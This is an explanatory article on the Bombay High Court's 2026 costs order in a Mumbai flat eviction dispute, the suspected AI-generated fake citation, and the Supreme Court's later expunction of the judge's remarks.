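# The Bombay High Court's 2026 costs order and warning over unverified AI legal research

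## The order, its date and the courts involved

On 7 January 2026 the Bombay High Court, the highest court in the Indian state of Maharashtra, ordered a film company, Heart & Soul Entertainment Ltd, to pay ₹50,000 in costs at the end of a long dispute over a flat in Mumbai. The company's director, Mohammed Yasin, had argued the case without a lawyer. His written submissions relied on a judgment called *Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates*, which neither Justice M.M. Sathaye nor the court's law clerks could find. Justice Sathaye wrote in *Mr. Deepak s/o Shivkumar Bahry Versus Heart & Soul Entertainment Ltd* (2026) that the submissions looked like the work of "an AI tool such as Chat GPT or alike". He warned that filing unverified material of this kind would lead to costs, and that an advocate who did it might be referred to the Bar Council, which disciplines lawyers. In March the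 Supreme Court struck the remarks about the missing judgment from the record but left the costs order in place.

Justice Sathaye directed the respondent company, Heart & Soul, to pay the costs. No advocate represented the company, and the only advocates in the case appeared for the owner of the flat, who won. Many readers learned of the order six months later, when it was wrongly described as a July penalty on lawyers. Even some of the careful early reports misidentified the payer. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions*, wrote that the judge imposed the costs on Yasin, the company's director. A company and its director are separate persons in law, so the debt is the company's.

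Justice Sathaye based the costs on an application, which he thought the company had filed to pressure the owner, and on the time that three benches of the court had spent on the case. His warning about AI comes four paragraphs earlier in the judgment. Accounts of the order usually give a narrower reason for the costs, but Bar and Bench, a legal news site, came closer than most by linking them to repeated adjournments as well as to the fake citation.

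### How a January order became a July penalty

Most of the January coverage had the main point right. *Bombay HC Fines Litigant ₹50,000 For Citing Fake AI-Generated Judgment* (Mahajani, 2026), in the Mumbai newspaper Free Press Journal, reported that a litigant had to pay. But an early paraphrase on the legal news site Verdictum placed the duty to check references only on the advocate, whereas Justice Sathaye had placed it on "the party, even an advocate using such tools".

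On 2 July the Supreme Court, in an unrelated insolvency case, declared zero tolerance for citing AI-generated precedents without verification. The next day the Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper, published *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire*, a column by T S Tijoriwala, a High Court advocate. The column does not mention the 2 July ruling. It opens with lawyers who submit fictitious case law, and the summary under its headline states that the Bombay High Court "has imposed costs and warned advocates". Anyone who stopped reading there would conclude that the court had ordered lawyers to pay. They would probably also date the Bombay order to July, because the column describes it only as recent.

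The body of the column is more accurate on this point, since it describes the person who paid as a litigant, but it draws three of its four Indian examples from one dispute over a flat. It first describes the Heart & Soul case by name, with the *Jyoti* citation and no mention of costs. It then describes "another recent case" in which the same court imposed ₹50,000 for a non-existent judgment that its clerks could not locate. These are almost certainly the same case, because the sum and the clerks' failed search match, and the wording closely resembles Benwal's January report of the Heart & Soul order, including the complaint about "dumping" irrelevant material on the court. The column uses the dispute a third time, without naming it, when it quotes a Supreme Court bench on the "menace" of AI-generated case law, a word that comes from the March order in Heart & Soul's own petition.

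Two smaller errors in the column affect how much the order proves. The columnist wrote that the court's registry had confirmed that no such judgment was ever delivered. Justice Sathaye recorded only that he and the clerks had searched for it without success, which is good evidence, but not confirmation, that the case is invented. The columnist also gave 2025 as the date of *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a Supreme Court matter about a trial court that had relied on four fake cases. The Supreme Court took it up in February 2026.

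Legal commentators have also made mistakes. Ojasvi (2026), in *Navigating the Crisis of "Phantom Precedents" and the Erosion of Professional Duty*, a law student's post for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, wrongly calls the Bombay filing a lawyer's submission. The post also says the court noticed a "predictive flattening" of the argument, but the giveaway features Justice Sathaye listed were green-box tick marks, bullet points and repetition.

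*Phantom Precedents*, published in Law and Other Things, makes more serious errors about the Supreme Court's follow-up. It dates the order to 26 March, attributes it to Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, and reports a holding that lawyers who cite fabricated cases commit professional misconduct. The official record, the Supreme Court of India's *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. Versus Deepak s/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026), is dated 20 March and names Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi. Their two-page order contains no holding about lawyers. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with *Usha Rani*, in which Justices Narasimha and Aradhe sat and spoke of misconduct. Courts now use the idea of a fake case to cover both judgments that do not exist and real judgments credited with passages they do not contain. The article's account comes close to the second kind, though there is no sign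 that a chatbot was involved.

The July story could rest on a different order, but news and web searches found none from the Bombay High Court in the middle of 2026 that made an advocate pay for citing a fake case. The nearest candidates do not fit. In April a bench of the court referred an advocate, Santosh Damodar Chande, to the Bar Council of Maharashtra and Goa. Raghuvanshi reported that Chande had claimed to represent six people who had never authorised him, and had told the judges about two civil court judgments that the records did not support. Raghuvanshi's report mentions neither AI nor costs.

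The other candidate came in the autumn. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports that two judges of the court set aside a customs commissioner's order of 11 August against the company Quanta Logistics. The commissioner had cited two Supreme Court judgments that appeared in no database, and the department could not produce copies when the company asked for them. An advocate exposed the fake citations, and the department agreed to reconsider the matter. Nobody paid a penalty. High Courts issue far more orders than journalists report, so an unreported one may exist, but none of the coverage points to it.

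### Courts, precedent, costs and advocates

District courts and other trial courts, where judges hear evidence and most disputes end, are at the bottom of India's court hierarchy. Law and Other Things puts their share at more than 43 million of the country's 49 million pending cases, and cites a study in which the median workload of a district judge was 4,270 cases a year. That is about 17 cases a day over 250 working days, which leaves little time to look up every judgment that a party cites.

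Tribunals and specialised authorities sit alongside the trial courts, and each decides one kind of dispute. For example, the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) hears insolvency cases, and the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT) hears appeals from it. The High Courts are above them. Each High Court covers one or more states or territories, hears appeals, and supervises the courts and tribunals in its area. The Supreme Court in New Delhi is at the top. A party who has lost in a High Court often has no automatic right of appeal to the Supreme Court and must ask for permission by filing a special leave petition.

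The dispute over the flat went through most of these levels of court. A rent authority ordered the company out in 2009, a commissioner reversed that decision the same year, the High Court restored it in January 2026, and the company then filed a special leave petition. *Usha Rani* started in a trial court in Andhra Pradesh. According to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*, that state's High Court realised that the trial judge's authorities were AI-generated and added a word of caution, but still decided the case on its merits. The losing side took the matter to the Supreme Court, which decided to examine what should follow when a judge relies on fake cases.

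Fake cases matter because Indian courts work by precedent (*stare decisis*), in which a court follows, or a party asks it to follow, an earlier judgment on similar facts. Article 141 of the Constitution makes the law declared by the Supreme Court binding on every other court in India. A High Court's rulings bind the lower courts in its territory, while courts elsewhere may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. Precedent lets people predict how a judge will treat them, provided that the earlier judgments exist and are available to read.

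The January judgment dealt with conflicting clauses in the agreement over the flat, some allowing office use and others only residence. Justice Sathaye followed an earlier Bombay decision, *Deepak S. Kavadiya*, in which the court read an agreement with a similar conflict as residential. He declined to apply a decision the company relied on because it concerned a shop selling devotional food, not a flat.

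A judge needs the text of an earlier judgment to follow or distinguish it. The company supplied no copy of *Jyoti* and no law report citation or neutral citation, the official number that identifies a judgment independently of any publisher. (The January judgment's neutral citation is 2026:BHC-AS:828.) Justice Sathaye could therefore neither follow *Jyoti* nor distinguish it. Had he taken it on trust, his own judgment would have become a precedent with no basis, and later courts might have relied on it in good faith.

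Costs are money that a court orders someone in a case to pay, either to compensate the other side or to mark bad conduct. The ₹50,000 was to mark bad conduct, and it went to the High Court Employees Medical Fund, not to the owner of the flat.

Courts usually order the party to pay costs, even where a lawyer handled the papers. *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*, by Thyagarajan, describes an example from the Supreme Court in October. Opponents objected that a compilation of judgments was full of AI-generated fakes, and the advocate who had filed it blamed the clients. The judges criticised the advocate for that, yet they first proposed costs against the clients, and dropped the idea on learning that one of them had died. Personal costs, which lawyers must pay out of their own pockets, are a separate and less common step, and the supposed July penalty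 would have been of this kind.

An advocate is a lawyer enrolled with a State Bar Council and entitled to argue in Indian courts. Advocates owe duties to the court as well as to their clients. The Bar Council of India, which sets national professional standards, told members of Parliament who asked about AI that a machine "neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court", while the advocate does both, Choudhury reported. Breaching those duties may be misconduct under the Advocates Act 1961. State Bar Councils hear most such complaints first, so the Bombay judges sent Chande's case to the council for Maharashtra and Goa.

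A party-in-person is a litigant, or a company's director, who argues without an advocate. Yasin needed the Supreme Court of India's permission to do this in March, and the judges granted it at the start of the hearing. A party-in-person signs what he files and can be ordered to pay costs. But he has no enrolment for a Bar Council to suspend, so the "stricter action" in Justice Sathaye's warning could not have applied to Yasin.

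### Timeline, January to November 2026

- 7 January: The Bombay High Court orders Heart & Soul to pay ₹50,000 and warns advocates of referral to the Bar Council.
- 16 January: LiveLaw and the Free Press Journal report the order, both describing the payer as a litigant.
- 27 February: The Supreme Court takes up the Andhra Pradesh trial court's use of four fake cases in *Usha Rani*.
- 20 March: The Supreme Court expunges the remarks in paragraph 22 of the Bombay judgment, meaning that they no longer stand on the record.
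- April: The Bombay High Court refers Chande to the Bar Council in a matter with no reported link to AI.
- 2 July: The Supreme Court rules that an advocate who cites AI-generated fake judgments without verification commits misconduct, according to Thyagarajan, in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*; the case is *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, as named by Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*.
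- 3 July: The Free Press Journal column brings the January order back into the news.
- 2 September: The Supreme Court's decision to set aside a ₹425-crore (₹4.25 billion) customs penalty that relied on fake cases is the subject of LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026).
- 15 October: The Supreme Court criticises an advocate for blaming clients over allegedly fake judgments, in *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*.
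- 7 November: Joshi reports that the Bombay High Court has quashed the customs order against Quanta Logistics by consent.
- 19 November: The Madhya Pradesh High Court's rebuke to the State government for citing a fake judgment reaches the press through Pahwa (2026), in *MP High Court Pulls Up State For Citing Fake, AI-Generated Judgment*.

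## The eviction case and the ₹50,000 costs order

Deepak Shivkumar Bahry, a film director and producer, owns Flat 105 in the Matruchhaya building at Oshiwara, a suburb of Mumbai. Heart & Soul Entertainment said it had occupied the flat since February 2006. Bahry and the company signed a contract that month to make a film called *Lara*. The company later said it had failed to release its film because of Bahry's reputation in the industry, and claimed that the contract gave it a charge over the flat for the money it had lost.

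The case concerns a "leave and licence" agreement dating from 5 January 2007. Under such an agreement, an owner permits someone to occupy premises without making them a tenant. It was to run for 22 months, until 4 November 2008, at ₹9,500 a month. Bahry ended it early, by a notice of 4 May 2008, alleging that the company had broken its terms. The company stayed in the flat and sued in the City Civil Court, alleging that Bahry had agreed to transfer the flat to it. Bahry denied this, and the civil court gave the company no interim relief.

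Bahry then applied for eviction under Section 24 of *The Maharashtra Rent Control Act, 1999*. Under that section, anyone who holds premises on a licence "for residence" must hand them back when the licence expires. If they don't, the owner can apply to an official called the Competent Authority, who must order eviction once satisfied that the licence has expired. The procedure is meant to be quick. An occupant needs permission to contest the application, and the authority should decide a contested case within six months where possible.

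The company obtained permission to contest the case. Bahry gave evidence and was cross-examined, while the company filed a note saying it would call no oral evidence. On 15 April 2009 the authority ordered the company to leave. By then the full 22 months had passed, so the licence had ended whether or not Bahry had been entitled to end it early.

The Act allows no appeal against such an order, only a revision, in which a senior State official checks that the order is "according to law". The company applied for one, and on 2 September 2009 the Additional Commissioner of Konkan Division, the region that includes Mumbai, set the eviction order aside. Bahry took the matter to the Bombay High Court the same year and waited about sixteen years for judgment.

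### Why Heart & Soul lost the flat

The Bombay High Court's *Mr. Deepak s/o Shivkumar Bahry Versus Heart & Soul Entertainment Ltd* (2026) is a 20-page judgment, mostly about the licence. Bahry had petitioned under Article 227 of the Constitution, the source of the High Court's supervisory power. A judge using this power does not rehear the case. The company made this point, citing a Supreme Court decision of April 2025, *K. Valarmathi v. Kumaresan*. Justice Sathaye accepted this limit but thought the commissioner's order was bad enough to justify intervening. He called it "perverse", a legal term for a conclusion that the material before the decision-maker cannot reasonably support. He then went through the commissioner's four reasons.

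The commissioner reasoned mainly that the company held the flat partly as an office, which would take the case outside Section 24. Clauses 1 and 9 of the agreement supported him by allowing "residential cum office" use or something close to it. Justice Sathaye replied that the commissioner had ignored the rest of the document. Clauses 2, 11 and 13 referred only to residence, and clause 13 restricted the flat to "the residential purpose only". In clause 14, the company had also accepted that Section 24 applied. The judge acknowledged that parties cannot give an authority powers by agreement, but held that the section covered this licence in any case.

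This was the most contestable part of the eviction ruling. Justice Sathaye counted three clauses against two, which is a weak way to interpret a contract, particularly when clause 1, which grants the licence, favoured the company. Section 24 makes a written licence conclusive evidence of the facts stated in it, but that helps little when the licence states two purposes. The wording of clause 13 is a better argument than the count. It was the only clause he quoted that used the word "only" about residence, and it also barred the company from carrying on any business in the flat. *Kavadiya* and a similar Bombay decision, *Harish Kumar Narang*, also supported his reading, and he considered Bahry's agreement more clearly residential than the one in *Kavadiya*.

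The commissioner had also relied on the film contract and the charge it supposedly created. Justice Sathaye held that this was outside the commissioner's powers, since a revision under Section 44 only examines whether the eviction order was lawful. An earlier decision, *Surendra B. Agarwal*, had established that the rent authority can proceed even while the two sides are litigating over the same premises in a civil court. In any event, the company's claim had failed, because the High Court set aside its arbitration award against Bahry in April 2011 and a two-judge bench confirmed that decision in August.

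Photographs of office furniture and a bill for a commercial electricity connection did not help the company either, because they showed how it had used the flat, and the case depended on what the licence allowed. The commissioner's last reason was that Bahry had failed to explain how the company came to be in possession again after a letter in which it appeared to have given the flat back. Justice Sathaye preferred the rent authority's view of the letter. It had no date or witnesses' signatures, and the company had avoided saying when it left. The judge added that the company would probably not have fought the petition so hard if it were not still in the flat.

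The company also argued that Bahry had lost the protection of the rent statute by breaking Section 30. That section forbids a landlord to use residential premises for commercial purposes or to let anyone else do so, with a penalty of up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ₹10,000. Bahry's advocate replied that a use the statute prohibits cannot be a defence to eviction. Justice Sathaye rejected the company's argument because the licence was residential and nobody had shown him any action against Bahry under Section 30.

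The judge gives nearly all of this reasoning before he mentions AI; the exception is his answer on the limits of Article 227. He does not rely on the missing case, *Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates*, so the company would have lost the flat even if it had never cited it. He also never says what point the company had cited the case to prove. The law reporter CDJ Law Journal published the judgment as *Deepak Versus Heart & Soul Entertainment Ltd., Mumbai* (2026). Its headnote, a summary of the holdings for lawyers, covers the licence, the photographs and the film contract but does not mention AI.

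Yasin's case also had weaknesses unrelated to research. He argued from documents but never gave evidence or submitted to cross-examination, so Justice Sathaye described his case as "purely argumentative". The judge added that many of his submissions concerned matters the court could not decide in the petition.

### Tick marks and a missing judgment

The company filed written submissions in February and April 2025. Justice Sathaye inferred that an AI tool had prepared them from their general tenor and from what he called "give-away features": green-box tick marks, bullet points and repetition. He treated the reference to *Jyoti* as the strongest sign. The judgment does not record anyone asking Yasin about the missing case or about chatbots, or any admission from him. The judge did not say when he and his law clerks searched for the case, so he may have discovered the problem only after the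 hearing, when Yasin could no longer answer.

Bullet points and repetition are weak evidence of AI use, since bullet points are common in documents of every kind and people who argue their own cases often repeat themselves. The tick marks are stronger evidence because they were probably the check-mark emoji that chatbots often put at the start of list items, which few people would type into a court filing by hand. *Unmasking Techno-Sophists*, by the security company NCC Group, lists emoji used as bullet points second among its signs of machine writing, after the long dash.

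Such lists have limits, which their compilers admit. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by the encyclopedia's volunteer editors, warns that text with these features may still be human work, because language models learned to write from human writing. It adds that some of the signs may not hold outside Wikipedia, which would include a Mumbai rent case. People who rely on style alone can accuse the wrong person. *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, from the American public broadcaster WHYY, describes a Reddit user named Campbell who had defended herself against accusations of using AI about a dozen times in five months.

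*Jyoti* is better evidence, though it too has more than one explanation. A chatbot may have invented the case, or Yasin may have copied the name from someone else's document or a website. The case may also be real but hard to find, because the usual databases do not carry that court's decisions or because someone misspelled a name. Such mistakes are easy to make. Benwal spelled the name both "Tusiani" and "Tulsiani" in his LiveLaw report on the order. He also wrote that the judgment was unavailable "even on the internet", which goes further than Justice Sathaye, who did not list where he and the clerks had looked.

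The first explanation is the most likely, given the tick marks and the well-known tendency of chatbots to invent cases. But all three raise much the same doubt about whether the company checked the case, because anyone who had found and read *Jyoti* would have had a copy to file, or at least a case number. The judgment gives a citation or case number for each of the six other authorities the company relied on, but neither for *Jyoti*. One of the six, *Valarmathi*, was decided on 29 April 2025, so some of the company's research was accurate and up to date. A filing that mixes real, recent cases with an untraceable one is harder to catch than one made up entirely of inventions, but the real cases don't suggest that someone checked every reference.

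Justice Sathaye was firmer about the failure to check the submissions than about the use of AI. He wrote that the court "strongly feels" that an AI tool had prepared them, but that it "finds" that the company had signed and filed them without verifying the contents. He could reach that finding without knowing which software, if any, Yasin had used.

In March, Yasin told the Supreme Court of India that he had never cited *Jyoti*, and the court did not decide whether he had. The filed submissions would settle the question, but neither court reproduced them in its order. For now, the best evidence that the company cited *Jyoti* is Justice Sathaye's account, which is good evidence because he was describing a document he had in front of him.

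### The duty to check and the warning to advocates

Justice Sathaye wrote that using AI as an aid to research "is welcome", but that whoever uses it must cross-verify the references and make sure that the material is "really relevant, genuine and in existence". He did not require litigants to disclose that they had used it. Verdictum's *Using AI Tool Is Welcome, But Advocates & Parties Must Cross Verify* included both the approval and the condition in its headline, which many later accounts did not.

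These are three separate requirements, and the company's list of authorities shows why searching for a case name is not enough. *Jyoti* failed the existence requirement. The Supreme Court's decision in *Central Board of Dawoodi Bohra Community* exists and has a citation, but the judge set it aside because the company never explained what it had to do with a flat in Oshiwara. He did not define "genuine", but the word most naturally covers a real judgment with an invented passage, which a person can detect only by reading the judgment.

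The company's remaining authorities were real and at least arguably relevant, but the facts did not support the company's use of them. It cited *S.P. Chengalvaraya Naidu*, a decision about fraud on the court, to show that Bahry had hidden documents, but Justice Sathaye found that he had hidden nothing. It cited *Suzuki Parasrampuria Suitings*, about litigants who shift their position, and contended that Bahry had relied on the possession letter and then denied it in evidence. The judge replied that the rent authority had already rightly disbelieved the letter. He treated these as ordinary arguments and did not suggest that making them was misconduct.

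The judge cited no statute, court rule or earlier decision as the source of the duty. That matters little for a litigant who signs a document and asks a judge to act on it, since few people would defend the opposite rule. But the lack of a cited source affects how far the passage could bind anyone. The eviction did not depend on the passage, and the judge gave other reasons for the costs, so other courts would probably have treated it as a remark made in passing. Indian courts may find such remarks persuasive but need not follow them.

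The judge warned that filing unverified material of this kind "is going to result in costs", and that for advocates the "even stricter action of referring to Bar Council may follow". He also condemned "dumping" documents on a court so that it has to work through "irrelevant or non-existing material". That objection covers real but irrelevant documents as well as fake cases, whether or not AI was used.

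The warning concerned future cases, and Justice Sathaye referred nobody to the Bar Council. The company had no advocate, and he had no complaint about the research of Bahry's advocates. He followed several of the decisions they cited.

### Who had to pay, and for what

The hearings in 2025 explain much of the judge's impatience. On 28 March Justice Madhav Jamdar heard the petition in full, and Yasin asked for an adjournment. On 7 May, two days before the court's summer vacation, Yasin said he needed three more hours to argue, and the case had to wait until after the break. On 22 August Bahry's side argued the whole case again before Justice N.J. Jamadar, and Yasin again asked for more time. Both sides then argued everything afresh before Justice Sathaye, who reserved judgment on 7 October.

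These adjournments account for only about six months of a petition that had been pending since 2009. They mattered mainly because three judges had to hear the same case, and Bahry had to pay for, or at least sit through, three full rounds of argument.

The company had filed its own application, Interim Application 6969 of 2025, asking the court to start perjury and contempt proceedings against Bahry and to make him produce official approvals for the flat's commercial electricity connection. If he could not, it wanted the authorities to register a police case against him for forgery. The perjury allegation was based largely on the undated possession letter. Yasin contended that Bahry had produced it and then admitted in cross-examination that its contents were incorrect. Justice Sathaye found no false affidavit and no deliberate suppression of facts. He held that the approvals were irrelevant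 to an eviction under Section 24.

He concluded that the application was "nothing but an attempt by the Respondent to pressurize the Petitioner". In the same paragraph, which mentions neither *Jyoti* nor AI, he added that the court had lost time unnecessarily, "not once but thrice", and that the company must pay costs for "such conduct".

The fake case, *Jyoti*, probably also counted against the company. Justice Sathaye discussed the adjournments and the unverified submissions together, as aspects of Yasin's conduct. He complained that the search for *Jyoti* had wasted "precious judicial time", and he repeated that phrase when he explained the costs, just after saying that filing such material would lead to costs. But he did not divide the ₹50,000, so nobody can say how much of it, if any, was for *Jyoti*. The pressure application and the repeated hearings would have justified a costs order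 without it.

Some press coverage made the link look firmer than it was. Mahajani reported in the Free Press Journal that the court had imposed costs for the adjournments and the fake citations "to deter such practices at the threshold". The article put those words in quotation marks, but they do not appear in the judgment. Bar and Bench used the same words without quotation marks, as its own summary of the judge's reasons. The headnote in CDJ Law Journal's copy of the judgment is closer to the text and records that the judge dismissed the perjury application "with costs".

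The judgment directs the "Respondent", which is the company, to pay the costs. Verdictum uses the same word, as does *Bombay HC imposes Rs 50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-Generated Submissions*, a summary from the legal publisher SCC Online. Mahajani made the same mistake as Benwal and wrote that the court had told Yasin to deposit the money.

The mistake is understandable because the criticism was aimed at Yasin. He asked for the adjournments and argued the application, and the judge introduced that part of the judgment as a discussion of the director's conduct. Justice Sathaye could have considered an order against Yasin personally, but he made none. The header of CDJ Law Journal's copy also lists Yasin among the "Advocates" who appeared, so anyone who read only the header could have thought that a lawyer was at fault.

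The company had from 7 January to 21 January to pay the High Court Employees Medical Fund and file proof of payment with the court's registry. The ₹50,000 was a little more than five months' licence fee at the 2007 rate. It was small compared with the damages available under Section 24 of the rent statute when a licensee stays too long, which are double the fee until the licensee leaves and here would be ₹19,000 a month. The January judgment awarded Bahry none of the compensation he had asked for in his original application, but it gave him the flat under an eviction order that he could enforce at once.

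## What the Supreme Court removed from the order in March 2026

Heart & Soul asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal in Special Leave Petition 3090 of 2026. The petition challenged the whole January judgment, including the eviction and the costs. At the hearing on 20 March, Yasin, appearing by video link, told Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi that he would contest only "certain observations" against the company in paragraph 22, about its citing a non-existent case.

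The Supreme Court of India's two-page order gives no reason for this retreat. The company had also applied to submit additional facts and grounds, and the judges closed that application without describing what those were. Senior advocate Madhavi Divan and four other lawyers represented Bahry at the hearing, but the order does not record whether they objected to anything Yasin asked for.

Yasin tried to explain that he had never cited *Jyoti*. The judges replied that "at the present we are not going into that issue", and expunged the remarks in the paragraph "as a matter of indulgence", meaning as a favour. They didn't decide whether the remarks were correct, so the order leaves open whether the company cited a fake case.

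The judges then added their own warning. They called the citing of non-existent judgments a "menace" that was "rampant in all Courts now", in India and throughout the world, and wrote that everyone needed to be careful about it. They also noted that the Supreme Court was already considering the matter, almost certainly referring to *Usha Rani*, which it had taken up three weeks earlier. Bar and Bench put the warning in its headline, *Citing AI-generated, non-existent judgments a growing menace in courts worldwide*, and reported the expunction further down.

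### What was in paragraph 22

Paragraph 22 of the Bombay High Court judgment has thirteen sentences. Seven deal with the company's filing: the tick marks, the missing case, the clerks' search and the failure to verify. The other six are more general and contain the duty to check AI research, the criticism of "dumping" material on a court, and the warnings about costs and the Bar Council.

Justice Sathaye ordered the payment of ₹50,000 in paragraph 35 and gave his reasons in paragraph 26. Paragraph 22 mentions costs only to say that "such practices" will lead to them.

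In the March order, the judges expunged "the remarks made in the aforesaid paragraph" without listing the specific sentences. The phrase could cover the whole paragraph or only the criticism of the company that Yasin had complained about. The table shows what is left of the January judgment on each reading.

| Part of the January judgment | Paragraph | Narrow reading: only the criticism of the company has gone | Broad reading: the whole paragraph has gone |
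|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the company cited an untraceable case and filed unverified submissions | 22 | Gone | Gone |
| General duty to verify AI research | 22 | Stands | Gone |
| Warning that advocates may face referral to the Bar Council | 22 | Stands | Gone |
| ₹50,000 in costs | 26 and 35 | Stands | Stands |

The narrow reading better fits the purpose of the hearing. Yasin objected to observations "against the petitioner", and the company had nothing to gain from deleting a warning addressed to advocates. The next sentences of Justices Bindal and Bishnoi also show that they shared Justice Sathaye's concern, so they had no obvious reason to remove his advice to check references.

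But the broad reading is closer to the words the Supreme Court judges used. They made no exception for the general sentences, and they introduced their own warning with "However", which could mean that they were replacing Justice Sathaye's warning with it. The paragraph is also hard to divide. Justice Sathaye criticises "this practice" straight after finding that the company had signed its submissions without verifying them, and without that finding it is unclear what the phrase refers to. Bar and Bench understood the request as one to remove the paragraph, although the order describes it as a request about certain observations within it.

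The judges probably intended the narrow reading. An advocate would still be wise to assume the broad one, because quoting a passage the Supreme Court may have deleted is a worse mistake than omitting one that survives.

The argument for an even narrower reading, that the Supreme Court's order removed only the sentences about *Jyoti*, is weak. That reading would leave in place the inference that an AI tool had written the submissions and the finding that nobody had verified them, even though *Jyoti* was the judge's main evidence for both.

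The costs are safe on either reading. Yasin did not challenge them, and the judges did not mention them. The best argument against them is that the fake case probably influenced the amount, so deleting the finding removes part of the order's basis. Indian courts have long recognised this problem. A passage in *Dr. Raghubir Sharan v. The State Of Bihar*, a case on the power to expunge, describes expunging as striking out part of a judgment and acknowledges that the conclusion may sometimes not follow from what remains. Here it still follows, because Justice Sathaye's stated reasons in paragraph 26 do not depend on the fake case, and the March order left them in place.

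### When Indian courts expunge remarks

The usual test comes from *State of Uttar Pradesh v. Mohammad Naim* (1964). In a case about one police officer's conduct, a High Court judge in Allahabad had written that no lawless group in the country had a criminal record close to that of the Indian police. The State government asked for these remarks to be removed, and the Supreme Court agreed.

The court set out three questions for deciding whether criticism of a person or an authority should stay in a judgment:

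- whether the person was before the court, or had a chance to explain or defend the conduct;
- whether there was evidence about the conduct that justified the remarks;
- whether the judge needed to comment on the conduct in order to decide the case.

The court also wanted judges to write with moderation and reserve. But it stressed that they must be free to express their views without fear, so a higher court should not delete a remark merely because it is unwelcome.

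Justices Bindal and Bishnoi did not mention *Naim* or go through its questions. If they had, the company would have had a respectable case. On the first question, Yasin argued at length before the High Court, but the January judgment does not record anyone asking him about *Jyoti*. He was also not in court when the judgment was delivered on 7 January, so he may have learned of the accusation only by reading it.

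The second question favours Justice Sathaye. He had the written submissions in front of him, and he described specific features of them.

The third question also favours the company, at least on the eviction, because the judge had already decided that Bahry was entitled to the flat. The question is harder for costs, because a judge deciding whether to penalise a party has to discuss how that party behaved, and a filing that sends the court looking for a non-existent case is relevant to that. But Justice Sathaye then gave other reasons for the costs, which makes it difficult to call the remarks necessary.

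The Supreme Court could therefore have removed at least some of the remarks on ordinary principles. The easiest ground would have been that Yasin seems to have had no chance to answer them. The sentence on the general duty to verify would have been much harder to remove this way, because the *Naim* questions concern criticism of someone's conduct and that sentence criticises nobody. The judges avoided these distinctions by granting the removal as an indulgence, so their order gives little guidance to the next litigant who wants similar remarks expunged.

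### What the order did to the rest of the judgment

When a higher court decides an appeal, its decision normally replaces the lower court's, even if the two agree, because two operative orders should not govern the same dispute at once. Lawyers call this merger. In *Kunhayammed & Ors vs State Of Kerala & Anr* (2000), Justice Lahoti gave the leading explanation of why a special leave petition is different.

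In that case, a family of 71 people had won a dispute with the State of Kerala over 1,020 acres of land. The Supreme Court dismissed the State's special leave petition in 1983, and the State then asked the High Court to review its own decision. The family objected that there was nothing left to review, because the High Court's decision had merged into the Supreme Court's. Lahoti, writing for three judges, rejected that argument. He divided the process into two stages, with the appeal beginning only once the Supreme Court grants leave. Until then, the petitioner is "still outside the gate of entry". The High Court's judgment remains operative if the Supreme Court refuses leave, and only a decision made after granting leave replaces it.

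The March order does not fit neatly into this scheme. Justices Bindal and Bishnoi changed the text of the judgment and then "disposed of" the petition, without granting leave or dismissing it. Yet Lahoti had written that the court has no power to change the order being challenged while it is still deciding whether to grant leave.

One answer is that the judges modified no order. Bahry still gets the flat and the company still owes ₹50,000, so they altered only what Justice Sathaye had written in reaching that result. Another answer comes from *Junior Telecom Officers Forum*, a 1993 decision that Lahoti discussed, in which the Supreme Court dismissed a petition after hearing both sides but also interfered to a limited extent with the order being challenged. Lahoti accepted that the court had in substance acted as an appeal court, even though it had never formally granted leave. The March hearing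 looks similar, because lawyers for the other side were present and the court made a limited change to the judgment.

The first answer is more convincing because Lahoti treated *Junior Telecom* as resting on its special facts, and an indulgence granted without examining the dispute does not look much like a decision on appeal.

The choice matters mainly to the company. If there was no appeal, the company can in principle still ask the High Court to review the January judgment, for instance because of an obvious error on the face of the record. If the Supreme Court acted as an appeal court, it probably no longer can. Bahry can enforce the eviction in either case.

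Neither answer means that the Supreme Court approved Justice Sathaye's reasoning about the licence. In the later case of *Shanmugavel Nadar*, a Full Bench of a High Court had assumed that the Supreme Court endorsed the law stated in an earlier decision when it dismissed appeals against that decision. The Supreme Court rejected that assumption and set aside the Full Bench's decision. The assumption would be even weaker here, because Yasin never asked the judges in March to consider the licence.

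Lahoti explained that when the Supreme Court gives reasons for refusing leave, any statement of law in those reasons binds other courts under Article 141. Justices Bindal and Bishnoi made no such statement in their order. They described a problem and advised caution, but did not define a duty or set a penalty for breaching it.

### How far an advocate can still cite the judgment

The January judgment mainly decided how to read a licence with conflicting clauses and what a commissioner may consider when reviewing an eviction order. Advocates can cite it on those questions, where it has the same authority as any other decision by a single High Court judge. It remains available under its neutral citation and as 2026 SCC OnLine Bom 209.

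The order is also still an example of costs for an application meant to put pressure on an opponent, and for repeated hearings. Most people know it as an example of costs for citing a fake case, but it is no longer safe to use it that way because in March the Supreme Court removed the only passage that connected the company with a fake case.

Advocates need to take the most care when citing the order on the duty to verify. Verdictum reported in January that the High Court had "held" that advocates must cross-check what an AI tool gives them, but this overstated a remark made in passing. Since the Supreme Court's March order, it is at best arguable that the remark still stands, and an advocate who quotes it should tell the court about that order.

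There is little reason to rely on it anyway, because the Supreme Court of India's ruling of 2 July, *Pooja Ramesh Singh Versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), is a much better authority for the duty to check. It is a full judgment in a civil appeal, and the court marked it as reportable. According to the summary in TaxGuru's *Decisions Based on AI-Hallucinated Precedents Unsustainable*, the court's zero tolerance extends to judges as well as lawyers.

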